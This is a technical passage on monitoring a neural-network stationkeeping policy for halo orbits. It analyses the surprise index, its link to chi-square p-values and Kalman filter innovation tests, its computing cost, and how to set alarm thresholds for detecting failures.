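where $\alpha_n$ is the weight of point $n$ and $\chi_{n,i}$ its state at time $i$. If trajectories that start to one side of the reference also end to that side, the covariance is positive.

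A hundred measurements of six numbers form a 600-dimensional vector, but the thirteen trajectories can differ from their mean in at most twelve independent directions, and in only six if the motion is nearly linear. In every other direction, the only spread is sensor noise. A departure that does not resemble some combination of the thirteen trajectories therefore passes as normal only if it is as small as the sensor noise.

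Some of those directions come from process noise. Julier and colleagues include it by appending the random disturbances to the state before choosing the points. Adding a three-dimensional random velocity change to a six-dimensional state gives nine dimensions and raises the number of points from thirteen to nineteen.

A Gaussian may still be too crude when errors grow large enough that the distribution of possible states curves along the orbit. *Nonlinear Propagation of Non-Gaussian Uncertainties* (2024) describes an alternative, the high-order Taylor map, which is a polynomial that converts a small initial deviation directly into the deviation at a later time. Its higher-order terms capture the curvature that a mean and covariance miss.

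### What happens without control

Even a perfect calculation of the uncertainty is of little use if it leaves out the manoeuvres. An initial standard deviation of 1 km along the unstable direction grows to about 1,500 km after one uncontrolled revolution. Under this prediction, the spacecraft has a 95% chance of being more than 100 km from the reference. Even the 2,499 km at which training episodes end is only 1.7 standard deviations away, although the linear growth formula is no longer accurate at that distance. A monitor that compared a single measurement with this prediction would miss almost any failure to stay within 100 km.

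Earlier measurements narrow the prediction. Suppose the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 5 km and there is no process noise. A reading at day 90 reduces the standard deviation of the day-180 prediction from 1,500 km to about 190 km. A reading one manoeuvre cycle before the end reduces it to about 13 km, since only one cycle of growth remains.

A model that assumes no control and uses earlier measurements treats good stationkeeping as a fault. If the day-90 reading is +40 km, the model predicts an offset of about 1,520 km at day 180. If the policy corrects the error and brings the spacecraft to within 10 km of its reference, the measurement is almost eight standard deviations from the prediction. This happens because the joint distribution permits large deviations as long as they look like uncorrected drift from a single starting point, and corrections break that pattern.

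*Station-Keeping Approach for Extremely Low Lunar Orbits with Solar Sailing* shows the effect of feedback in a different setting.

This 2026 study started its simulated spacecraft with random errors of about 250 m in position and 5 mm/s in velocity, and ran each case with and without feedback. Without feedback, the orbits spread widely over 60 days, and many left the permitted region.

### Putting the policy in the loop

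A designer can include the policy by simulating the whole control loop. In the one-dimensional example, let the policy respond to a reading by moving the spacecraft $-g$ times that reading by the end of the cycle. The true offset $e_k$ then follows

$$e_{k+1} = (a-g)\,e_k - g\,v_k + w_k,$$

with $a=2.4$, and its variance follows

$$P_{k+1} = (a-g)^2P_k + g^2R + Q.$$

The first term is what remains of the old error, and the $g^2R$ term appears because the policy also reacts to sensor noise. If $g$ is between 1.4 and 3.4, the spread settles at a fixed value. With the noise levels used above, the standard deviation of the true offset develops as follows.

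| | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | After 3 cycles | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 28 km | 70 km | 168 km | Grows without limit |
| Full correction ($g=2.4$) | 19 km | 19 km | 19 km | 19 km |
| Two-thirds of the correction ($g=1.6$) | 19 km | 23 km | 25 km | 28 km |

The policy also changes the covariances between measurements at different times. The covariance between the first two measurements falls from +240 km² without control to −60 km² with full correction, because a reading that is too high makes the policy push too far the other way.

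A neural network does not respond in proportion to its input, so the real calculation needs simulated flights. The sigma-point method still works, but it needs a dimension for every random quantity that affects the path. The initial state contributes six dimensions, and each of the eight manoeuvres adds three for a random velocity change and six for sensor noise. That makes 78 dimensions, which require 157 simulated trajectories.

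Many mission studies instead use Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random errors for each flight. *High-Fidelity Baseline Design and Station Keeping Analyses for Earth-Moon Vertical Orbits* (2026) simulates 100 five-year flights of a conventional controller at a low level of navigation error and 100 at a high level. A hundred flights give a reasonable estimate of the spread at each time, but they are too few to estimate a full 600-by-600 covariance matrix. The estimated matrix would have zero variance in most directions until the designer added the sensor noise.

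The simulation must also include the errors that the spacecraft will experience. *Optimization-Based Formation Flight on Libration Point Orbits* (2026) includes errors in the initial orbit, sunlight pressure, navigation and manoeuvre execution. It omits momentum unloads because small uncrewed spacecraft can schedule them just before a stationkeeping manoeuvre, which then corrects the disturbance. Bonasera, Bosanac and colleagues instead included momentum unloads as the only disturbance in their long simulated flight. Predictions from either simulation would be wrong for a spacecraft with the other's errors.

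Navigation error can also vary around the orbit. *Autonomous Navigation and Station-Keeping on Near-Rectilinear Halo Orbits* (2025) simulates the navigation filter together with the controller for elongated halo orbits near the Moon. Manoeuvres needed the least fuel at the point in the orbit where the filter's estimate of one velocity component was least uncertain. A model with a single fixed navigation covariance would set the expected spread too wide in some parts of the orbit and too narrow in others.

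Taylor maps can also include a neural controller. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018) computed them for trajectories that a network steers near a reference. In *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (2024), Origer, Izzo and colleagues extended the idea to events whose time is not known in advance, such as the moment a lander reaches an altitude of 1 km. They tested it on an interplanetary transfer, an asteroid landing and a drone flying through a gate. The approach would suit a halo mission with a requirement on velocity at a plane crossing. However, the polynomial is reliable only for initial errors within its radius of convergence, and a polynomial with finitely many terms gives only an estimate of that radius.

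### Four expectations and what their alarms mean

A designer can predict the measurements from the reference alone, from the dynamics and the commanded manoeuvres, from a simulation that includes the policy, or from a learned model.

| Expectation | An alarm means | It can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference alone | The measurements do not fit a flight near the required path | A spacecraft that stays on its path at too high a fuel cost |
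| Dynamics given the commands | The spacecraft did not respond to its commands as modelled, or the sensor model is wrong | A bad manoeuvre that the thrusters carry out correctly |
| Dynamics with the policy simulated | The flight differs from this policy's simulated flights | A fault that the simulated flights share |
| Learned world model | The flight differs from what the model learned to predict | Depends on whether it receives actual commands or simulates the policy |

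If the prediction comes from the reference alone, the reference supplies the mean, but the designer still has to choose the spread. If the spread includes only sensor noise of 5 km, a permitted offset of 50 km is ten standard deviations out. The designer might therefore allow a standard deviation of 50 km, which puts the 100 km limit at two standard deviations. The covariances between times also matter. A spacecraft that sits 60 km to one side for a hundred readings meets the requirement. If the model treats those readings as independent, it counts one harmless offset a hundred times, and their squared distance along that axis is $100\times(60/50)^2=144$, when the expected value is 100 with a standard deviation of 14.

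A prediction based on the commanded manoeuvres tests only whether the dynamics model fits, so a monitor that relies on it can miss the policy's errors. Suppose the first reading is 0 km, but the policy commands a manoeuvre that will carry the spacecraft 150 km off its path. The model predicts +150 km, with a standard deviation of 19 km. The next reading is +155 km, which is far outside the 100 km band but close to the prediction, so the monitor raises no alarm. A model of normal stationkeeping would have predicted 0 km, and the same reading would have been about eight standard deviations away.

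Predicting from the commanded thrust helps reveal thruster outages like those Shrivastava and Oguri model, but a single missed manoeuvre may still be hard to detect. In the earlier example, with a first reading of +10 km and a command of −24 km, the model predicts −4.8 km. If the thrusters never fire, the average reading is +19.2 km, only 1.3 standard deviations from the prediction. If the monitor used the delivered thrust instead of the command, even this discrepancy would disappear.

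Simulating the policy does not by itself remove the trap. If the simulated policy is the one on board and acts on the same measurements, it issues the same commands. After a reading of +10 km, the full-correction policy commands −24 km, and both models predict −4.8 km with a standard deviation of 19.1 km. A permanently biased policy will have the same bias in simulation, so the expected measurements will centre on the wrong path.

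A closed-loop expectation can catch a bad manoeuvre if similar manoeuvres are rare in the flights used to build it. Such a manoeuvre might occur when a fault corrupts the command on board, or when the policy receives an observation far outside the simulated conditions. The designer should first check that the simulated flights meet the requirement. Otherwise, a measurement that matches the expectation shows only that the policy is behaving as usual.

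### Learned world models

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, trained a neural network to take the place of the dynamics equations. Their probabilistic world model predicts a sequence of future states from an initial state and a sequence of actions:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_T \mid s_0;\, a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}).$$

The model combines a variational autoencoder, which generates varied outcomes from random hidden quantities, with a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps. It can represent distributions with several peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot. The training data came from random actions, so the model does not depend on any one task or policy.

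To make a forecast, Acharya and colleagues give the model one real observation. A planner chooses an action, the model draws a possible next state, and the planner responds to that state. They repeat this to the end of the task, generate many trajectories, and count how often each outcome occurs. The same model could instead predict a flight from recorded commands, so it can provide either an open-loop or a closed-loop expectation, and the trap therefore applies to it too. An alarm could also occur because the network learned the dynamics badly. Because the network predicts states rather than measurements, a monitor would need to add a sensor model.

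The experiments used two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and pushing an object, in versions with random disturbances and with partly hidden states. Training data would be harder to collect in a halo orbit, because random manoeuvres would soon send the spacecraft away from the region of interest. The main equations of motion are well known, so a learned model would probably be most useful for the small forces they leave out.

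*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* points out that a forecast from one initial observation can also quickly become stale. Later work has kept the general approach. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) applied self-assessment to uncrewed aircraft in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*. Valiente and Pilly added an output to Dreamer-v3, an existing world model, to predict whether a robot will finish its task and in which fifth of the allowed time. The underlying model also reconstructs the robot's sensor inputs, which is closer to what a measurement monitor needs than a direct forecast of success.

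### The expectation in the surprise-index test

Ratheesh and colleagues tested a policy from *Incorporating Observation Uncertainty into Reinforcement Learning-Based Spacecraft Guidance Schemes* (Boone, Bonasera and colleagues, 2022). They describe the comparison as one against "a reference model of its expected behavior" and assume no process noise. They do not say whether the thirteen sigma-point trajectories included the commanded manoeuvres, a simulated policy or no control.

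Their equations don't make clear whether the prediction includes the control input. The formula for the mean without process noise has no control term, but the nonlinear dynamics function they use for the spacecraft, $f(x,u)$, takes a control input.

The results make it unlikely that the model used the actual commands. When the simulated flights began with the same uncertainty as in training, the average index stayed near 0.5 while the spacecraft kept to the orbit, but the index dropped as the trajectories diverged. A model that used the commands would have predicted most of that divergence, so the index should have stayed near 0.5 unless the sigma-point approximation became inaccurate. The mean was therefore probably the reference trajectory.

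The covariance is harder to infer. If it came from uncontrolled trajectories, the manoeuvres would have been surprising unless their effects were small compared with the sensor noise. The fall in the index could then reflect both the distance from the reference and corrections that the model left out. If the covariance came from simulations with the policy, the fall would mean that the flight had departed from the policy's usual behaviour. Anyone repeating the test will have to choose between these two covariances, and the choice could change the index for the same flight.

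## Computing the surprise index along a trajectory

The surprise index condenses the comparison between the measurements and the expectation model into one number between 0 and 1. It is the total probability, under the model, of every set of measurements that is less probable than the set that arrived:

$$SI(y) = \sum_{y'\,:\,P(y')<P(y)} P(y').$$

An index near 0 means the measurements were very surprising, because the total probability of getting less probable ones was small. Suppose a sensor can return four readings, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If it returns the 15% reading, only the 5% reading is less probable, so the index is 0.05.

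Raw probability is a poor measure of surprise because it shrinks as measurements accumulate. *An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence* (Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel, 2015) gives the example of a fair coin. Any particular sequence of 5 tosses has a probability of about 3%, and any particular sequence of 20 has a probability of about one in a million, although both models describe the coin equally well.

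### Origins in medical diagnosis

The index goes back to Habbema's 1976 work on detecting combinations of diseases. According to *Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 1991), Habbema proposed a set of "surprising" observations that has a total probability below some threshold and contains only observations less probable than every observation outside it. In the sensor example, with a threshold of 10%, the set contains only the 5% reading. An observation in the set prompts a closer look at the case. Laskey wanted such warnings because a diagnostic program can confidently misdiagnose a patient whose disease is missing from its model.

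Zagorecki and colleagues write Habbema's idea as the sum above and suggest uses in autonomous systems. One is to find out which of several diagnostic models, for avionics or propulsion say, fits a set of error messages. (Their text picks the model with the lowest index, but by their own definition that model fits worst, so they presumably mean the highest.)

Two other measures are easy to confuse with this one. Weaver's surprise index of 1948 divides the expected probability of an outcome by the probability of the outcome that occurred, so a high value means surprise. It is one of three measures examined in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013). The Box criterion, which Theimer recommends to people who test new systems in *Bayesian Model Checking* (2022), differs from Habbema's sum only in that it includes outcomes exactly as probable as the observed one, and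 therefore the observed outcome itself.

| Probability of the reading | Habbema's index | Box criterion | Weaver's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.05 | 7.3 |

Habbema's index and the Box criterion treat ties differently, which matters when many outcomes are equally probable. No sequence of coin tosses is less probable than any other, so Habbema's index is 0 for all of them, indicating maximum surprise. The Box criterion is 1, which makes more sense. With Gaussian measurements, the probability of an exact tie is zero, so the two agree.

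### Why the sum is usually intractable

To calculate the index directly, a computer has to list every possible set of measurements, find the probability of each, and add up the probabilities that are lower than the observed set's. Thirty yes-or-no variables already have about a billion combinations. A hundred spacecraft measurements contain 600 numbers, and if each could take only ten values, there would be 10^600 combinations. Laskey calls the calculation intractable for realistic Bayesian networks (models that link many variables through conditional probabilities), as do Zagorecki and colleagues.

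Laskey's way round this is to compare the model with a crude rival, or "straw model", that captures one way in which the real model might fail:

$$c = \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{straw}}(y)}{P_{\text{model}}(y)}.$$

If the real model is correct, the chance that $c$ exceeds $K$ is less than $2^{-K}$, so a straw model will fit a thousand times better at most one time in a thousand. Computing $c$ takes only two probabilities and no list of alternatives. For a spacecraft, the straw model might describe a flight in which the thrusters have stopped firing. However, the designer has to think of the failure beforehand, which the surprise index does not require.

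Zagorecki and colleagues estimate the index by sampling. Their program draws random cases from the model and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their log probabilities. It then assumes that these log probabilities follow a normal distribution and uses it to estimate the fraction that fall below the observed case's log probability. Their short paper gives no figures for the accuracy of this approximation.

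### The closed form for Gaussian measurements

Ratheesh and colleagues avoid both the list and the sampling by assuming that the measurements are jointly Gaussian. For $k$ numbers with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the probability density is

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^k |\Sigma|}}\; e^{-\epsilon/2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is again the squared distance from the mean, scaled by the covariance. The factor in front of the exponential is the same for every possible $y$. A lower density therefore always means a larger squared distance $\epsilon$, and the sets of measurements with the same density form an ellipsoid around the mean. All the less probable measurements lie outside the ellipsoid that passes through the observed one. Since $\epsilon$ follows a chi-square distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, the probability outside the ellipsoid is

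$$SI(y) = P\left(\chi^2_k > \epsilon\right).$$

For one measurement of six numbers, this becomes a formula for a pocket calculator:

$$SI = e^{-\epsilon/2}\left(1+\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{8}\right).$$

| Squared distance | Surprise index |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 6 (the expected value) | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.17 |
| 12.59 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.003 |

If the six errors are independent, a squared distance of 12.59 could come from one error of 3.5 standard deviations and five of zero, or from six errors of 1.45 standard deviations each. The index is 0.05 in both cases, though an engineer would look for different causes.

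We can also use the closed form to check the bell-curve approximation of Zagorecki and colleagues. Where the true index is 0.05, their formula gives 0.029 for six numbers and 0.047 for 600. The approximation is therefore reasonable for long sequences but poor for single measurements.

For continuous quantities, "less probable" refers to density, which depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the logarithm of a quantity is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the quantity is measured as 1. If the monitor uses the logarithm, the reading is 0, the most probable value, so the index is 1. But if it uses the quantity itself, values somewhat below 1 have a higher density, and the index is 0.52. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) notes the same weakness in a related check. Changing units or rotating the axes does not affect the spacecraft's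 index, but switching from position coordinates to range and angles can.

### Adding measurements

Suppose the sensor is worse than the model assumes, with a noise variance 1.5 times as large, and that uncertainty about the spacecraft's state is negligible. Each measurement then has an expected squared distance of 9 instead of 6. At that distance a single measurement gives an index of 0.17, which is unremarkable. The evidence accumulates quickly:

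| Measurements | Degrees of freedom | Squared distance | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 30 | 45 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 60 | 90 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 600 | 900 | Less than one in a trillion |

Uncertainty about the state makes the fault hard to detect at first. If this uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 km in each direction and the model assumes sensor noise of 5 km, the first measurement has an expected squared distance of only 6.6, and the index at that distance is 0.36. If the motion is nearly linear and has no process noise, the uncertainty affects only six of the 600 directions after 100 measurements. It then makes almost no difference, and the expected squared distance is still at least 897.

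Because of this sensitivity, an engineer who underestimates the sensor's standard deviation by 5% may see a low index on a good flight. With 100 measurements, a noise variance 10% above the assumed value gives an expected distance of 660 and an index of about 0.045.

Computing the index over many measurements can instead hide a fault that affects only a few numbers. If one component of a six-component measurement is off by five standard deviations and the other five are typical, the index for that measurement alone is about 0.00004. Among 600 otherwise typical numbers, the same error lowers the index only to 0.24.

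An index that covers all measurements since the start also recovers slowly after an excursion. Suppose an excursion adds 100 to the squared distance by the fiftieth measurement, raising it to 400 when the expected value is 300. The index is then about 0.0001. If the spacecraft returns to its path and the next fifty measurements are normal, the distance rises to 700 when the expected value is 600, and the index is still only 0.003.

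### The index as a p-value

A p-value is the probability, if a model is correct, of data at least as extreme as the observed data. The surprise index is a p-value that treats lower-density data as more extreme. Ratheesh and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the index is closely connected to p-values but, unlike them, needs no hypothesis test to give it a meaning.

*Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980) proposes the same tail probability as an overall check of a model. When the mean and variance are known precisely and the $n$ measurements are independent, this check compares the sum of the squared standardized deviations with a chi-square distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom. *p-Values for Credibility* (Held, 2017) uses the version for a single number to compare clinical trials. The variance in that version combines uncertainty about the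 true effect with the trial's error, just as the variance of a spacecraft measurement combines uncertainty about the state with sensor noise.

Ratheesh and colleagues knew of no exact formula for the surprise index, even in special cases, but such formulas already existed under another name. Their paper's contribution is to apply the index to a sequence of correlated measurements from a moving system and to a learned policy.

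A p-value can be used without accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) and *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) both treat tail probabilities of this kind as measures of surprise. The p-value becomes part of a test when someone chooses a level that triggers an action, as in a monitor that raises an alarm when the index falls below a set threshold.

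The equivalence is useful because statisticians already know how to interpret such numbers. If the model is right, the index is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so at any given time one in twenty flights that follow the model has an index below 0.05. The probability that the model is right also depends on how probable the measurements are if the model is wrong and on how often the model is wrong, so an index of 0.05 does not mean that the model has a 5% chance of being right.

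The prediction must also not depend on the data used to test it. *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017) notes that one can compute a p-value from the prior prediction without fitting the model. If the analyst fits the model first, the same data both shape the prediction and test it. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) describes the result as somewhat self-fulfilling for one common type of check, whose p-values tend to cluster around one half.

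A spacecraft operator could make this mistake by fitting an orbit to two measurements and then checking the same measurements against it. The twelve numbers in the two measurements have an expected squared distance of 12 before the fit, and fitting six orbital values by least squares reduces it to 6. If the operator still uses twelve degrees of freedom, a squared distance of 6 gives an index of 0.92, so a typical flight looks far too good and a moderately bad one may look normal.

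### The index as a sum of NIS values

Kalman filters have a similar test. At each step the filter predicts the next measurement, and the difference between the measurement and the prediction is the innovation $\nu_k$. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) sets out the standard model, in which the innovation has covariance

$$S_k = H P_k^- H^T + R.$$

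Here $P_k^-$ is the uncertainty of the predicted state and $R$ is the sensor's uncertainty. The normalized innovation squared (NIS) is $\nu_k^T S_k^{-1}\nu_k$. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that the NIS can be computed without the true state and follows a chi-square distribution if the filter is well tuned.

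One can compute the surprise index without estimating the state from the data, which is why Ratheesh and colleagues present it as a complement to NIS tests. In a linear Gaussian system, however, the two calculations give the same number.

The reason is that the joint probability of a sequence is the product of each measurement's probability given the earlier ones, which is what the filter calculates. In matrix form, the joint covariance factors as

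$$\Sigma = L\,S\,L^T,$$

where $S$ has the innovation covariances $S_1,\dots,S_N$ in blocks along its diagonal, and $L$ is a lower triangular matrix with ones on its diagonal. Multiplying the deviations from the mean by $L^{-1}$ subtracts from each measurement whatever the earlier ones predicted, and leaves the innovations. Therefore

$$\epsilon = (y-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu) = \nu^T S^{-1}\nu = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\nu_k^T S_k^{-1}\nu_k.$$

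This factoring is a version of the Cholesky decomposition, a standard way to split a covariance matrix into triangular factors. *The Equivalence Between the Cholesky Decomposition and the Kalman Filter* (Eubank and Wang, 2002) covers its link to the filter. QuantEcon's online lecture *The Kalman Filter and Vector Autoregressions* describes the same step as "whitening" a sequence, which removes the correlations between its members.

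The stationary platform from the discussion of covariances illustrates the identity. The standard deviation was 10 km for its position and 1 km for its sensor, and the suspicious readings were +10 km and +5 km. Their joint squared distance is 13.06. A filter first predicts a reading of 0 km with a variance of 101 km², so the first NIS is 100/101 = 0.99. It then predicts 9.90 km with a variance of 1.99 km². The second reading is 4.90 km lower, which gives an NIS of 12.07 and a sum of 13.06. The separate values also show that the surprise came with the second reading, which the joint index does not show.

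The filter must use the same starting uncertainty, dynamics, noise and treatment of manoeuvres as the expectation model. An ordinary navigation filter receives the commanded manoeuvres, so the sum of its NIS values measures surprise relative to an expectation based on the dynamics and those commands. This index can miss the policy's errors. To check whether the spacecraft is following its required path, the monitor needs a second filter with a model of normal stationkeeping.

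### Practical differences from an NIS test

Engineers usually use an NIS test to check for values that are either too high or too low. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) divides the average NIS by the number of values in each measurement, so the result should be close to one. A higher result means the filter underestimates its errors or has a bias, and a lower one means it overestimates its errors.

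Ratheesh and colleagues treat an index near 1 as unsurprising, but an index that stays near 1 is also evidence against the model. If a software fault replaced every measurement with its predicted value, the index would be exactly 1 and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

Filters may also discard measurements with a very high NIS, a practice called gating. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* studies how this selection distorts the statistics of a filter that is otherwise correct. Suppose a filter rejects every six-number measurement with an NIS above 12.59. If the noise variance is 1.5 times the assumed value, the average NIS should rise from 6 to 9, but the average over measurements that pass the gate is only 6.9. A monitor should therefore add up the NIS values before the gate removes any.

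The identity no longer holds exactly when the dynamics are nonlinear. An unscented Kalman filter places a new set of sigma points around its latest estimate at every step, as the equations in *The Kalman Filter* (2016) show. Ratheesh and colleagues instead follow one set from the beginning. Near an unstable orbit those points spread far apart over a revolution, so the filter's approximation is probably better and the two results may differ. Any difference would reflect the quality of the approximations.

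### Computing cost

The direct formula requires inverting the joint covariance matrix, which is 600 by 600 for 100 measurements. Ratheesh and colleagues therefore used only 100 evenly spaced measurements per revolution. They warn that the calculation might become intractable for large systems or long periods, and leave more efficient methods to future work.

The work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its size, so a matrix with 600 rows takes roughly 216 million multiplications and one with six rows takes about 216. Even if each filter step needs a dozen operations of the smaller size, inverting the large matrix takes several hundred times as much work as a hundred steps. After ten years, or twenty revolutions, the joint matrix would have 12,000 rows, fill more than a gigabyte of memory and take 8,000 times as much work to invert, while the filter's work per measurement would stay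 the same.

Spacecraft computers have long been able to run such filters. *A Square-Root Kalman Filter Using Only QR Decompositions* (2022) describes how James Potter made filtering reliable enough for the Apollo guidance computer by storing covariance matrices in factored form. The factored filter needed half as many bits for the same accuracy.

For the covariance in the spacecraft test there is another shortcut, which gives exactly the same index even though the dynamics are nonlinear. That covariance consists of independent sensor noise plus the spread of thirteen sigma-point trajectories:

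$$\Sigma = \bar R + D\,W D^T.$$

The matrix $\bar R$ contains the sensor noise, each column of $D$ is one trajectory's departure from the mean, and $W$ contains the weights. With $r = y-\mu$ and $b = D^T\bar R^{-1}r$, a standard matrix identity gives

$$\epsilon = r^T\bar R^{-1}r - b^T\left(W^{-1} + D^T\bar R^{-1}D\right)^{-1}b.$$

The only large matrix to invert is $\bar R$, which splits into separate six-by-six blocks. The matrix in brackets has thirteen rows. If a point has zero weight, its column drops out. Computation time is therefore a weak objection to the surprise index in this application.

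### Tests of the formula and the sensor model

Ratheesh and colleagues first tested the closed form on the stationary platform, in two dimensions, by comparing it with a brute-force calculation on a grid of possible measurements. The two agreed well. This confirms that the formula and the program are correct for Gaussian data, but it does not show whether the method works for spacecraft.

Next, they simulated a spacecraft that follows its halo reference exactly and varied the true noise of its sensor. They ran five batches of 100 simulations and kept the monitor's assumed noise the same in all of them.

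| True noise variance compared with the assumed value | Average index |
|---|---|
| 0.5 times | Quickly rises to 1 |
| 0.75 times | Quickly rises to 1 |
| Equal | About 0.5 |
| 1.5 times | Falls to 0 |
| 2 times | Falls to 0 |

These results are what the chi-square formula predicts, and they show that the nonlinear calculation works as intended.

A correct model should produce an average index of 0.5, but a model that gave 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half would have the same average. The full distribution of the index would be a better check. The prediction of 0.5 also assumes that the simulated spacecraft varies as much as the model expects, and here it did not vary at all. With the 10 km and 5 km used above, a spacecraft exactly on its reference would typically start with an index of 0.98. The published average was near 0.5, which suggests that the assumed state uncertainty was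 small compared with the sensor noise.

### Tests of the learned policy

In the main experiment, the policy from Boone and colleagues used noisy measurements to choose the fifteen manoeuvres in each revolution. The researchers ran 100 simulations with the starting covariance used in training, 100 with three times that covariance and 100 with five times. The larger covariances correspond to standard deviations 1.7 and 2.2 times the training level.

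In all three sets, the spacecraft followed the reference for more than two-thirds of the revolution before the average index fell from about 0.5. It fell earlier when the starting uncertainty was larger.

The index stayed near its normal average until the trajectories diverged, so it probably responded to later departures from the reference and not directly to the larger starting errors. If the monitor had assumed the covariance used in training while the simulation used five times that covariance, the first measurements should already have been surprising, unless sensor noise dominated.

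Some runs diverged even at the trained level, and Ratheesh and colleagues show two of them. In one, the example of good performance, the index stays above 0.8 for most of the revolution, then drops sharply near the end as the spacecraft begins to leave its path. In the other, the spacecraft leaves its path and the index falls much earlier. These two runs are the best evidence that the index can track an individual failure, because the path and the index are shown together for each.

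The paper does not report how many runs diverged, and the average index gives only a rough idea of the number. If a fifth of the runs have an index near 0 and the rest are normal, the average is 0.4. The averages also do not show how reliably or how early a monitor would have warned of each failure, which matters to an operator with only one spacecraft.

### Missing comparisons

All the spacecraft results come from simulation. Because the model has no process noise, a monitor using it in real flight would rate small, harmless disturbances as more and more surprising as measurements accumulated. Assuming full-state measurement is also optimistic for deep-space navigation.

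Ratheesh and colleagues do not set an alarm threshold or report rates of false alarms or missed detections. They also do not compare the surprise index with the simplest alternative, checking the distance between the measurement and the reference. If a sensor measures the full state, this check can run at every step and tests the requirement more directly.

The index could still be better than a distance check in some cases, because it accounts for velocity, the sensor's accuracy and the expected relationship between errors at different times. A distance check with a limit of 100 km uses none of this information and gives no warning until the spacecraft is already far away. But an overall measure can also miss an error that a simple, specific one detects. Suppose that sensor noise has a standard deviation of 5 km, that the model allows for no other spread, and that 100 readings along one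 axis are all shifted by 3 km. The shift adds 36 to a squared distance of 600 and lowers the index to only about 0.15. The average of the 100 readings along that axis has a standard error of 0.5 km, so the same shift puts it six standard errors from zero.

Bailey and Box pointed out in 1980 that an overall check does not show how the data disagree with the model, and they considered checks of particular assumptions more useful to an investigator. For stationkeeping, these checks might include the average offset along each axis, the component along the unstable direction and the response to each manoeuvre.

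### Other measures of surprise

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) separates measures that use the probability of an observation from those that use changes in belief. Shannon surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability, belongs to the first group. For Gaussian measurements it equals $\epsilon/2$ plus a constant, so it ranks sets of measurements from the same model in the same order as the surprise index. The index is easier to read because it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the typical value of Shannon surprise depends on the number of measurements and their units.

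Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, criticize existing surprise measures because they score observations one at a time and can signal surprise in only one direction. The surprise index avoids the first problem when it covers a whole trajectory, but the second applies to it as Ratheesh and colleagues use it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues instead track how new observations change the mutual information between a system's inputs and outputs, meaning how much one reveals about the other. In simulations that included mapping pollution, a system that used this measure to decide how to sample was more accurate and stable than systems based on older measures. The method suits systems that learn as they operate. A stationkeeping policy with fixed weights does not learn during operation, but the measure might help to update a learned expectation model.

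## Setting alarm thresholds and measuring detection

To use the surprise index as an alarm, an engineer must choose the values at which the monitor reports a problem. The average index of 0.5 that Ratheesh and colleagues found over 100 simulated flights does not show what to expect from a single healthy flight, because under a correct model the index is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average can also hide failures. It has a standard error of about 0.03, and one failed flight with an index of 0 lowers it by only 0.005, so about a dozen of the 100 flights would have to fail before it fell by two standard errors.

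The index also needs an upper limit, because values that stay near 1 are evidence against the model. This could happen if navigation software averaged pairs of readings before passing them to the monitor, which would halve the noise variance. The spacecraft may be fine, but the monitor would be less sensitive to real errors. An engineer who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm at one check could allow 4% for low values and 1% for high ones, and treat a high value as a reason to inspect the data.

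### Repeated checks

A monitor checks many times, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. With an alarm level of 0.05 and 15 independent checks per revolution, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{15} \approx 0.54.$$

A ten-year mission has about 300 checks, so the operator should expect 15 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in ten years below 5%, the level for each check has to be

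$$1-0.95^{1/300} \approx 0.00017.$$

For a single measurement with six components, this raises the limit on the squared distance from 12.6 to 26.6. A fault that shifts one component by four standard deviations gives a squared distance of 22 on average, so it would usually trigger an alarm at the lower limit but not at the higher one.

Monitoring several quantities separately creates more chances for a false alarm. Conlon and colleagues' delivery robot computed one index for the number of craters in view and another for the number of dust zones. It reassessed its chance of success whenever the lower index fell below 0.05. If the two indices were independent and uniform, a false alarm would occur at about 10% of steps, and the chance of at least one in 15 steps would be 79%. The robot could tolerate false alarms because each one only triggered an extra simulation, but a spacecraft that changed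 controllers at every alarm could not.

The 54% figure applies to checks on separate NIS values, which are independent if the model is linear, Gaussian and correct. Successive values of the cumulative index share most of their data, so they tend to rise and fall together. Fifteen checks of the cumulative index at the 0.05 level give roughly a 20% chance of at least one false alarm. On average, 5% of checks still raise a false alarm, but these come in fewer, longer runs.

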